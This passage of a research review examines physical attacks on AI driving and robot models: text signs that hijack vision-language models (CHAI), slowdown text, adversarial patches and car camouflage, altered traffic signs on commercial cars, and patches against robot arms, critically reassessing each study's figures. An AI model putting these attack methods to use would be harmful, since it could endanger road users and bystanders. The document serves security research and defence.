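These figures probably overstate how often the signs controlled the vehicle. Ling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the target word appeared anywhere in the model's output, so a model that merely mentioned the sign could count as hijacked. A model that stopped for a good reason could also count if the target word was "stop". Their results tables don't include rates without a sign, which would have shown how often the target word appears anyway.

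The study's results on distance and angle are more useful because they are all scored the same way. With the physical vehicle, GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, where none of the six models exceeded 36%. At 60 degrees from straight on, the rates were only 3% to 31%, so Ling and colleagues' description of the attack as highly robust to viewing angle doesn't hold for steep angles. In simulation, GPT-4o still followed the sign in 61% to 76% of cases at that angle, so the simulators overstated how well the attack would work in a real building. Larger signs should work from farther away, and a vehicle driving towards a sign will eventually get a good view of it.

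### Conflicting instructions and newer models

Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, object that CHAI doesn't test whether a sign can override a user's instructions. If someone shows a model a road and asks what the vehicle should do, a sign may be the most specific guidance available. They consider an explicit instruction that conflicts with the sign to be a harder test. The criticism fits the driving task better than the landing task, where the model was told to avoid people and obstacles and often chose the dangerous roof anyway.

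Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on helpful signs as well as misleading ones. For example, a sign directing a car to the right might lead it around a roadblock or over a cliff. The models could read well but often made little use of signs in their decisions, at rates below 10%. Those with better spatial perception gave more weight to misleading signs than to helpful ones. A vehicle that ignores every sign will also ignore warnings, so low obedience does not by itself make a vehicle safe.

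*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares models that plan tasks for robot arms. Over 1,800 trials per model, attacks succeeded 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly but irrelevant message never caused the attacker's outcome, so the presence of text alone doesn't explain the results. More detailed instructions from the user didn't help, and the success rate on Gemini rose to 41.2% when the user's command included rules.

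GPT-4o's 27.0% on the robot arm is far below its rates in CHAI, but the tasks differ and the rates are calculated differently. The robot-arm figure is an average over 20 attacks, including weak ones, while CHAI reports results for signs already selected by a search. For a defender, the strongest sign matters more than the average one, because an attacker can choose which to print.

Qwen3-VL's low rate shows that a model can read text and still resist most of these attacks, but not whether Qwen3-VL would resist signs designed specifically for it. All the models in these two comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published test of CHAI's signs on a model released in 2026. The high rates for GPT-4o are therefore good evidence about systems built on that model but only weak evidence about current systems.

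### Text that slows a robot down

A sign can also cause trouble by delaying a decision without changing it, because models that reason in words before answering take longer when they write more. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, searched for readable text that prompts a model to reason at length about hypothetical driving problems instead of the scene in front of it.

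The text was developed on one model, Gemma3, and four versions were then tested on 3,000 new road images. Average delays grew by a factor of 2.25 to 6.96 on Gemma3. On Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, which were not used to develop the text, the factors were between 1.15 and 3.11, so the attack transferred across models but became weaker. In a separate test on 100 images, random text had almost no effect, with factors from 0.97 to 1.04, which rules out the possibility that any long sign slows the models down.

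The effect also occurred with a printed sign. In a single office scene, with the sign about two metres from a camera on a stationary robot, delays grew by a factor of 4.74 for Kimi-VL and about 2 for the others. Han and colleagues measured how long the models took to answer and did not test what a moving robot would do while waiting.

The consequences of a delay depend on how the vehicle uses the model. In one example, an answer took 8.2 seconds with random text in the image and 47.7 seconds with the attack. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 114 metres in 8.2 seconds, so a model this slow couldn't handle emergency braking even without an attack. If the model only plans the route while a faster system handles obstacles, a longer delay might just be inconvenient. A robot that stands still while waiting would lose time, but one that continues with its last command could hit something.

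### Would a bystander notice?

CHAI's signs are large enough for people to read, but people who notice one may not recognise it as an attack. A notice that calls a roof safe, or a board that directs traffic to the left, can look ordinary. There may be nobody on a private rooftop to see the sign. Even a suspicious bystander may have no way to warn the vehicle's operator in time.

None of these studies measured how often people become suspicious. Alvaro Cardenas, a co-author of CHAI, told UC Santa Cruz that the team was still comparing attacks by how well they escape human detection. Ling and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate only how readable the text was, on a five-point scale. The volunteers scored it 2 at five metres, where the models rarely followed the signs. A sign too small for people to read comfortably is therefore unlikely to work reliably against these models.

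Writing a sign in a foreign language might hide its meaning from people nearby who don't know that language. Burbano and colleagues give examples of a driving model following signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Ling and colleagues found that the effect of switching from English depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 95% in English to 87% or 88% in Chinese, French and Spanish, but GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 98% to between 19% and 24%.

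However, people and models don't always see the same words. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each overlaid two texts, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. Ten participants, two for each image, read both texts correctly 96% of the time. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read the outlined text in 80% to almost 100% of cases but the shaded text in at most 1%. The study didn't test whether models would obey the text, and this method wouldn't hide a command from people, who could read both layers. But a person who finds a harmless message on a sign can't assume that the model has read the same one.

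## Roadside patches against driving models in simulation

The signs in CHAI work because models can read their text, which passers-by can also read. An adversarial patch has no readable message, and in an advertising panel it might pass for abstract art or a faulty screen. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina tested such patches on three open vision-language models built for driving. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a patch made each model recommend a dangerous action. The companion paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a patch made for one model also works on the others.

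### A bus shelter and a billboard

Both papers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the city scene, a car approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. The patch fills a one-square-metre panel on a bus shelter and comes into view about 30 metres away. The attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating. In the highway scene, the car travels at 85 km/h in the right-hand lane, beside a concrete barrier. The patch measures two metres by one metre and is on a roadside billboard that comes into view about 80 metres away. The attacker wants the model to recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

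The team chose the three models from more than 20 candidates because their code is public and they need only a camera. Dolphins has a CLIP encoder and answers in ordinary sentences. OmniDrive has a related encoder, EVA-CLIP, and includes 3D coordinates in its answers. LeapVAD first lists critical objects, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and then chooses an action with either a fast or a slow decision process.

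The attack is black-box, so the optimiser estimates gradients by trial and error. It makes two versions of the current patch, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and checks which brings the model's answer closer to the attacker's goal. After several pairs, it adjusts the patch in the direction that worked best.

The team estimates that each patch takes about 6,000 queries. This figure seems to exclude the five slightly altered copies of each version that the optimiser also tries, which would bring the total to 30,000. An attacker couldn't send that many queries to a passing car, so they would need a copy of the model to develop the patch on.

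### Scoring answers in different words

The optimiser must score sentences, coordinates and lists in the same way, so the team encodes both each answer and a target sentence with CLIP's text encoder. The target sentence recommends the dangerous action and gives a reason for it. The score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, so an answer can get closer to the target without using the same words.

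To measure success, the team took a frame every half second as the car approached and counted the frames in which the model recommended the dangerous action:

| Model | Crosswalk | Highway | Both scenes | Without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1% | 79.2% | 76.0% | 3.8% |
| OmniDrive | 71.8% | 75.6% | 73.5% | 5.1% |
| LeapVAD | 68.4% | 81.7% | 75.0% | 6.3% |

The patches clearly had a large effect on the models' answers. The combined rates differ by only 2.5 points, too little to rank them given the reported margins of error. The same laboratory has found that vision-language models resist older attacks, so the figures don't show that these models are easier to fool in general.

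At the crosswalk, the patch often kept the models from mentioning the pedestrian. Dolphins mentioned a pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and 21% with it. For LeapVAD, the figure fell from 95% to 48%. LeapVAD recommended the dangerous action in 68% of frames with the patch, so in at least 17% of frames it must have mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended that action. On the highway, the same calculation gives an overlap of at least 34% for both LeapVAD and OmniDrive. A model can therefore mention a hazard and still recommend driving into it, as GPT-4o did when it followed CHAI's signs in the DriveLM test.

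These measurements are automated and don't fully capture what the text means. CLIP's text encoder was trained on image captions, so it may give similar vectors to two sentences that mention the same objects but recommend opposite actions. The team counted pedestrian detections by searching for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing". A description that said there were no pedestrians would count as a detection, so the patches may have hidden more pedestrians than reported. Neither paper reports a comparison with human readers.

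The longest unbroken run of misled frames averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, or three to four seconds, depending on the model and scene. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a car couldn't protect itself by waiting for three to five frames to agree. The crosswalk runs just about fit into the time the car takes to reach the patch, but the highway runs are too long. At 85 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 3.4 seconds, or about seven frames, yet LeapVAD's average run was 7.8. The paper also indicates that the patches failed at 30 metres or more, which would leave time for only two or three frames. Perhaps the car drove more slowly than the paper states, or the team sampled frames more often. Until somebody explains the mismatch, the highway runs are weak evidence about how long a patch would mislead a fast-moving car.

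### From one model to another

An attacker who rents a billboard can't know which model each passing car uses. The companion paper therefore tests every patch on all three models, and measures transfer as:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{ij}}{\text{ASR}_{ii}}$$

Here ASR is the attack success rate, *i* is the model the patch was made for and *j* is the model it is tested on. At the crosswalk, the patch made for Dolphins succeeded 76.0% of the time on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive. Its transfer rate is 58.3 / 76.0 = 0.77, so it kept 77% of its strength. The full results for the crosswalk were:

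| Patch made for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73% to 91%, with slightly higher rates on the highway. They also made a single patch for all three models, which succeeded 64% to 70% of the time. Combining the models' predictions lowered success rates by only 8 to 15 percentage points.

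In a separate count, transferred patches misled the models in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames, compared with 78.5% to 89.1% for patches used on the model they were made for. It isn't clear how this count differs from the table, because the paper defines success there as a share of frames too. The table's figures can't be shares of successful trials, because each combination had only five trials, so every share would be a multiple of 20%.

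The transfer rate is also easy to misread, because a patch that is weak on its own model gets a high rate. On Dolphins, the LeapVAD patch has a transfer rate of 0.91 and the OmniDrive patch 0.73, but their actual success rates, which an attacker would care about, were much closer, at 65.2% and 61.7%.

One of the published transfer rates doesn't follow the paper's formula. The LeapVAD patch succeeded 72.1% of the time on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so its transfer rate should be 1.01. The paper reports 0.85, which is the result of dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead of LeapVAD's 71.7%. The highway table has the same error. Applied consistently, the formula gives crosswalk rates from 0.73 to 1.01.

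The correction weakens the paper's main explanation for transfer. Fernandez and colleagues argue that Dolphins and LeapVAD are especially vulnerable to each other's patches because both have CLIP-based encoders, while OmniDrive's EVA-CLIP gives it some protection. But the corrected crosswalk rates, averaged over both directions, are 0.86 between Dolphins and LeapVAD and 0.91 between LeapVAD and OmniDrive. The highway results are in the same order. These data don't show that patches transfer better between models with more similar encoders.

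The encoders could still explain why patches transfer at all, since all three belong to the same broad family. *Dolphins* (2023) reports that the model's developers kept the CLIP encoder frozen while they trained other parts for driving, so any weakness in CLIP would have remained. The companion paper attributes 77% to 82% of the models' vulnerability to their encoders, but doesn't explain how it calculated these shares. A more convincing test would be to build the same driving model with two different encoders and show both versions the same patch.

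### What the two scenes leave out

Fernandez and colleagues made and tested their patches in the same two scenes on one CARLA map, so their results don't show whether a patch would work at another bus stop. While optimising the patches, they shifted the position by a few pixels and slightly varied the brightness and contrast. The view changes much more as a real car approaches, since a panel looks six times as wide from five metres as from 30. Yuan and Zhang's tests showed that such changes of view can defeat a patch.

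A real panel can also be dirty, wet or covered in reflections. The team cites earlier research to argue that weaknesses found in simulation reliably carry over to physical systems, but also calls for tests with real displays on a closed course.

The companion paper compares each patch only with no patch, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern. Comparisons with a panel of random noise or an ordinary advertisement would have shown this.

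### A stop sign that isn't there

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, tested many more scenes and models, using photos instead of a simulator. They altered about 1% of each of 992 street photos recorded by real cars so that a model would report a stop sign where there was none. GPT-4o suggests a surface where someone could plausibly attach a patch, and an optimiser adjusts the patch's shape and pixels. The optimiser uses several CLIP encoders to move the photo's vectors towards those of a generated picture of the target, without querying the model under attack.

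The team then asked 12 models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for 40.3% of photos, GPT-4.1 for 26.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 for 14.5%. The lowest rate of the 12 was 10.9%. Every model's rate was zero without the patch, as expected, because the team had removed photos that already contained a stop sign. Two older patch methods succeeded at most 8.8% of the time.

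These results give better evidence than the Clemson papers do that weaknesses in CLIP-type encoders carry over to other models, because the patches were made with CLIP encoders alone and still misled commercial models from several companies.

The success rates are well below Clemson's 73.5% to 76.0%, probably because Clemson's optimiser could query the model under attack and use any colours. Guo and colleagues allowed only faint changes to the photo so that people would be less likely to notice. Patch size doesn't explain the difference, because Clemson's patch spans only 5% to 7% of the image's width, and less than 1% of its area, ten metres from the crosswalk.

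This faintness is a problem for a physical attack, because each patch slightly alters one photo, and a car that has moved forward a metre sees a different image. The team tried the method in ten real scenes but show only one successful example and give no success rate. They also left out Dolphins and similar models, arguing that these work only in narrow settings. The most effective of the five defences they tried cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4o to 16.8%. All five are more general than NutVLM, a defence designed for driving models.

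### Painting a whole car

A driving model can't ignore other cars the way a driver might ignore a billboard. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers an entire simulated car with an adversarial texture. The optimiser looks for a texture that makes the vectors inside the driving model Dolphins as different as possible from those it produces for the same car with normal paint, on the theory that this will spoil the answer to any question rather than produce a particular answer.

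On images from CARLA, the texture led to wrong driving plans in 78% of cases, wrong predictions in 56% and wrong descriptions of the scene in 28%, so the model's advice again went wrong more often than its description. A random texture caused none of these errors. The Clemson papers lack this control. The result suggests that a random pattern on the bus shelter wouldn't have misled Dolphins much either, although this test used a painted car rather than a roadside panel.

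Kong and colleagues say that the attack works mainly when the attacker has access to the model's internals. They tested it with a camera five or ten metres from the car, looking down at angles of 22.5 to 67.5 degrees. The attack succeeded less often at shallower angles, and the camera of a following car looks almost straight ahead. Success also fell from 78% at five metres to 56% at ten.

The texture wasn't tested on a physical object. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), printed camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of vision models. These rates were lower than in simulation, which the paper attributes mainly to differences between CARLA's scenes and the real ones. According to *R-PGA* (2026), earlier camouflage research usually ignored or simplified lighting and how different materials reflect it.

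Camouflage can also threaten systems without a language model. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) presents a fixed pattern, painted on a car, whose appearance from another car changes with the viewing angle as both cars move. A conventional driving system miscalculates the painted car's position, classifies it as cutting in, and brakes.

### Breaking the link between video frames

A patch on a panel misleads a model for several frames because it stays in view. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, instead try to break the coherence a model relies on to connect one frame to the next. Their method first alters the important objects in selected frames, then changes the regions where objects are moving so that neighbouring frames no longer match. The attacker would need access to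 the camera feed to edit the video.

On 800 dashcam videos, the motion stage raised the attack's success rate from 32.6% to 71.0% on Video-LLaVA and from 45.0% to 84.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, both general-purpose models. On Dolphins, a driving model, the rate barely changed, from 46.9% to 46.2%. The researchers suggest that training specifically for driving makes a model more robust.

Their scoring method makes both findings doubtful. It counts an attack as successful if the word overlap between the model's descriptions before and after the attack is below 0.5. The overlap is the number of distinct words found in both descriptions, divided by the number found in either. If the original description is "The car slows down for a pedestrian", the harmless rewording "A vehicle brakes because someone is crossing" has an overlap of 0.08 and would count as a successful attack. "The car speeds up for a pedestrian"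 has an overlap of 0.56 and would not count as one.

In Kong and colleagues' tests, a random texture reduced the average of three word-based similarity scores from 1.0 to 0.60 without causing any errors in planning, prediction or perception. Many of the successes on video could therefore be only changes in wording. Dolphins might seem robust simply because it repeats stock driving phrases, which would keep the word overlap high even when the meaning changed.

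### Did any of the answers steer a car?

The evaluations of PhysPatch, the camouflage attack on Dolphins and the video attack all measure what a model writes about images. The Clemson papers describe their experiments as closed-loop, but they recorded the car's approach, extracted frames and asked the models for recommendations. Neither paper reports braking, steering or collisions. If the highway car had followed advice to turn right for three seconds, it would probably have hit the barrier before it passed the billboard.

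In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches in the CARLA simulator and let three complete driving systems, none of them based on language, control the car. Patches designed to stop the car often worked on different systems, but those designed to steer it sometimes fooled the neural network without moving the car as intended, because other software overrode the prediction. In two of the systems, the car steers towards the next GPS point on the route if the predicted path points too far away from it.

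A rule like that might catch Clemson's advice to turn into the barrier, but it wouldn't catch advice to accelerate at the crosswalk, because the car would still be on its route. Stopping that error would take a separate obstacle check, such as one using radar or lidar.

Even when an attack affects the planned path, it can have a high success rate but change safety only modestly. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports tests of a patch on four driving planners that don't use language. On one recorded drive, the patch had a 100% success rate against all four, but the largest increase in the collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random texture also had a 100% success rate against one planner, with no change in collisions.

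In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) did let a language-based model drive, but they corrupted its text input, not its images. They tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which write out their reasoning as they plan a path. Typing errors and similar noise in the text made the simulated car deviate significantly in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo 1, successful attacks led to only about three or four additional collisions in a test of 50 clips. Simple software that tidied the text before the model read it made the attacks much less effective. In separate tests on recorded scenes, the stated reasoning and the planned path were only weakly linked, and each sometimes changed when the other hardly did. If image attacks have the same effect, a count of dangerous recommendations like Clemson's could overestimate or underestimate how often the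 car would drive dangerously.

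## Altered traffic signs tested on commercial cars

A few research teams have tested traffic-sign recognition software in cars that people can buy, which none of the driving experiments so far did. This feature reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and shows them to the driver. It typically uses conventional detectors, although carmakers don't publish the details.

### A single car in 2019

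In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial system. They altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. The changes were all in shades of grey, which can pass for wear or sun damage.

The attack was black-box, so the team designed about 1,500 signs against its own classifiers, showed them on a television and filmed the screen from several angles. They ran the images through a different classifier and kept about 100 signs that misled it from more than 90% of the positions where it recognized the original sign. They then chose a smaller set by hand and printed it at full size.

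On a test track in the Negev desert, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. Signs that the car ignored counted as failures, but those that froze its sign recognition for about a minute counted as successes. The signs were heavily selected and tested on one unnamed car, so the result shows that such attacks are possible but is weak evidence of how many other cars are vulnerable.

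### Thirty attacks on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, September 2024) was the first large measurement of altered signs' effects on commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

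The team focused on hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign stop the car from recognising it. They reproduced three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and made two versions of each, one optimised against the detector YOLO v5 and the other against Faster R-CNN. The cars had five sign-recognition functions between them, which gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

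| Car | Sign | Still remembered after 60 seconds? | Attacks that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Without stickers, every car recognised every sign it supported. The two successful combinations each worked all three times, but the overall success rate was 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models.

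The results in those papers were also a poor predictor of which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate, 18.9%, but was one of the two attacks that succeeded. FTE had the highest, 89.8%, but failed in all ten of its combinations, even though its developers had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

A standard 95% confidence interval can be calculated from three identical results, although Wang and colleagues argue that such results leave nothing to test statistically. If all three attempts succeed, the interval for the true success rate extends down to 29%, and if all three fail, it extends up to 71%. The low overall rate is therefore much better established than the result for any single combination.

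The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is closer to a maximum, because it includes every car sold by the five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four of them.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason for the failures is spatial memorisation, in which a car stores a recognised sign's type and location until it has passed the spot, however long that takes. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the place. In every run, three of the cars responded as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking would typically have lost the sign within three seconds.

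It is hard to hide a real sign from a car that stores the signs it detects, because the stickers have to work during the entire approach. If they fail for a moment, the car can detect the sign and store it. The same memory helps an attacker who uses a false sign, since the car only has to accept it once.

Suppose the camera takes 20 frames during the approach, and treat the frames as independent. An attack that hides a real sign in 90% of frames, and a false sign that the car accepts in only 10%, then have these chances of success over the whole approach:

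$$P(\text{hidden throughout})=0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

$$P(\text{accepted at least once})=1-(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The hiding attack succeeds nine times as often as the false sign when measured frame by frame, but the false sign is about seven times as likely to fool the car.

Real frames aren't independent. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so stickers that work in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, where the stickers work in all 20 frames or in none, the chances return to 90% and 10%. If success also depends on distance, an attack could average 90% by working in every frame except two at middle distance, and the car might then recognise the sign on every approach.

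Wang and colleagues' own measures allow for distance by using a separate success rate for each stretch of the approach:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,d/(nvt)}\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

SysHA estimates how often a hiding attack succeeds over the whole approach, and SysAA does the same for a false sign. The approach has *n* stretches. In stretch *i*, *h*ᵢ is the share of frames in which the attack hides a real sign, and *a*ᵢ is the share in which the detector accepts a false one. The car can first recognise the sign at distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a sign, so it gets *d*/(*vt*) chances to store it. The formulas treat these chances as independent, the same simplification as in the 20-frame example, but with longer intervals.

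The results depend heavily on *t*. The tests on parked cars showed that one second was long enough, but they did not show whether a shorter time would be enough. If an attack hides a sign in 90% of frames at every distance as a car travels 30 metres at 30 mph, SysHA is 79% when *t* is one second and below 1% when *t* is 0.05 seconds. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range of *t*.

They printed stop-sign attacks made with full access to the detector, filmed them outdoors and applied the formulas to the results. FTE hid the sign in 47.5% of frames on average but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, and its SysHA was 5.2%. SIB's hiding attack worked in 87.1% of frames, and its SysHA was 45.1%. The detector accepted SIB's false stop sign in only about a third as many frames as SIB's hiding attack worked in, but the false sign's SysAA was 87.6%.

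Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the only function the attacks defeated was on a car with memory. Some attacks probably just didn't transfer to the cars' software. The slow speed may also have mattered. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four at 30 mph, so these cars had more time to recognise the signs than they would on a road.

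### False signs on two production cars

Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they calculated their figures for false signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a later team with some of the same members, tested false signs on real vehicles. The team used an image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that recognition systems detect as traffic signs. They optimised the designs against YOLO v5 and used CLIP to steer them away from telltale features such as the word "STOP".

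The researchers printed 60 cm posters that imitated a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing, and drove cars from two leading brands past them. They made ten runs for each scenario and cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of all runs. They don't report runs with an ordinary poster for comparison, but a car is unlikely to display a 5 km/h limit by chance.

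This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, but the posters were also newer and better designed than the attacks Wang and colleagues reproduced. Testing both kinds of attack on the same car would separate the two explanations.

The posters were somewhat conspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the images contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign, and only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life.

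Ma and colleagues recorded what the commercial cars displayed, but not whether they slowed down. In a simulator, their false stop sign made a car stop in all ten runs, while three older designs never made it stop. The car recognized the older designs only at close range, when it had too little time to respond. SysAA would count such late recognition as a success, so it can overstate the effect on driving.

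### Language-based models in production and pilot cars

Wang and colleagues tested cars from 2023 and 2024. Several companies have since added vision-language or vision-language-action models to their driving systems, and they give those models very different amounts of control.

In Waymo's robotaxis, a vision-language model advises the network that plans the car's path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model was trained with Google's Gemini and interprets camera images of unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the model can prompt the car to turn around even though the lane is clear. A separate encoder combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The planning network uses the output of both. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026),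 the vision-language model is too slow for real-time control. The car also uses detailed maps, and an independent layer checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws.

Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, describes a similar division in *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). Its model gives the planner structured information about the scene but doesn't output a path, and a faster system with formal safety rules keeps control. Mobileye doesn't specify in the announcement which cars already use the model.

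Two Chinese carmakers let the model drive under a human driver's supervision. Li Auto reports in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) that its MACH VLA model is in mass production. The model combines lidar and camera data and handles perception, prediction and planning together. An earlier model came as standard in two cars that Li Auto began delivering in August and September 2025. In September 2026, the company started sending a second-generation model to nearly a million existing users, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026).

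XPENG (2026) says its VLA 2.0 goes from vision to action without first translating the scene into language, and relies less on detailed maps. The company planned robotaxi trials with the same system for later in 2026. S&P Global's *Xpeng unveils mass-produced Level 4 robo-taxi built on GX platform in Guangzhou* calls the robotaxi's model "pure vision", which suggests that the robotaxi has no lidar to cross-check its cameras.

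NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, the software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, combines an AI system that does the core driving with a conventional safety system that runs in parallel. NVIDIA says its Alpamayo vision-language-action model is deployed on the AI side, but Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* reports that Alpamayo is used to train smaller production models and doesn't run directly in cars. Both descriptions could be right if the deployed version is one of the smaller models.

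It is less clear whether Tesla's cars use a vision-language model, and two sets of release notes do not settle the question. Those reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) list an improved vision encoder with better understanding of traffic signs. Those in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* list extending "reasoning" beyond destination handling as a future improvement.

### What the other sensors and checks could catch

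Lidar and radar can detect an obstacle whatever the camera model outputs, but they are much less useful for catching a false speed limit. Waymo says it uses cameras to read street signs, so the other sensors provide little backup for that task.

Even if a map shows that a junction had no stop sign last week, a Waymo car can't simply trust the map over its camera, because Waymo wants its cars to respond to temporary stop signs and sudden detours. Written commands like those in CHAI pose the same difficulty, because the car must sometimes take instructions from strangers. For example, one purpose of Waymo's vision-language model is to interpret a police officer's hand signals.

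The independent check on the planned path should stop a car from obeying a sign that directs it into pedestrians. A false road-closure notice might pass the check, since a needless detour breaks no traffic law and causes no collision. The detour would be a nuisance for one car but could cause serious disruption if it affected a whole fleet.

These are inferences from the companies' descriptions. There appears to be no published test of altered signs, patches or written commands on any production or pilot car known to use a vision-language or vision-language-action model. In the closest work, Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted Alpamayo's text input in simulation. The low success rates that Wang and colleagues found are weak evidence that these cars would resist such attacks, because they tested stickers designed for conventional detectors, not written commands. CHAI's high success rates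 are an equally poor guide, because its small robotic car took commands directly from GPT-4o.

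## Patches that disrupt robot arms

A vision-language-action model controls a robot arm directly, so researchers can measure whether an attack changes what the machine does as well as what a model writes. Most experiments take place in simulation, but they are closed-loop and often involve hundreds of movements per task.

### From camera frame to arm movement

In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the whole process inside OpenVLA as one formula:

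$$\mathbf{y}=f_{\text{act}}\Big(f_{\text{llm}}\big(\big[f_{\text{prj}}(f_{\text{v}}(\mathbf{x})),\ \text{tok}(c)\big]\big)\Big)$$

Here **x** is the camera frame, *c* is the instruction, and the functions are the encoders (*f*ᵥ), the projector (*f*ₚᵣⱼ), the language model (*f*ₗₗₘ) and the step that decodes its output into a movement (*f*ₐ꜀ₜ). The seven numbers in **y** control the robot hand's movement in three directions, its rotation about three axes, and the opening and closing of the gripper.

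A patch can act at several points in this process. It can distort the tile vectors, and the error then carries into every later step. It can disturb the attention layers that connect a word such as "bowl" to the part of the image that shows the bowl. It can imitate the robot's own arm, which the model has to find in the image to work out where to move. An attacker can also target the output by looking for a pattern that changes the movement itself or the vectors just before they are converted into a movement.

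*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes patches that disrupt a robot's movements. One of its attacks, UADA, makes the action values that OpenVLA outputs as wrong as possible. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) call this the first systematic study of such patches, but note that UADA needs full access to the model and relies on the way OpenVLA encodes actions. Later teams tried to design attacks that don't need full access or depend on that encoding.

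### The LIBERO tasks

Nearly all the figures come from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial tasks identify an object by its position, such as a bowl between a plate and a ramekin. The Object tasks vary the item to pick up, the Goal tasks vary what the robot should do, and the Long tasks take more steps. A run succeeds if the robot finishes the task within a time limit.

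Papers on these attacks usually report the share of failed runs as the attack success rate. That can mislead, because even without a patch, OpenVLA failed 48% of Long tasks in Xu and colleagues' tests. The share of tasks completed with and without a patch is easier to interpret.

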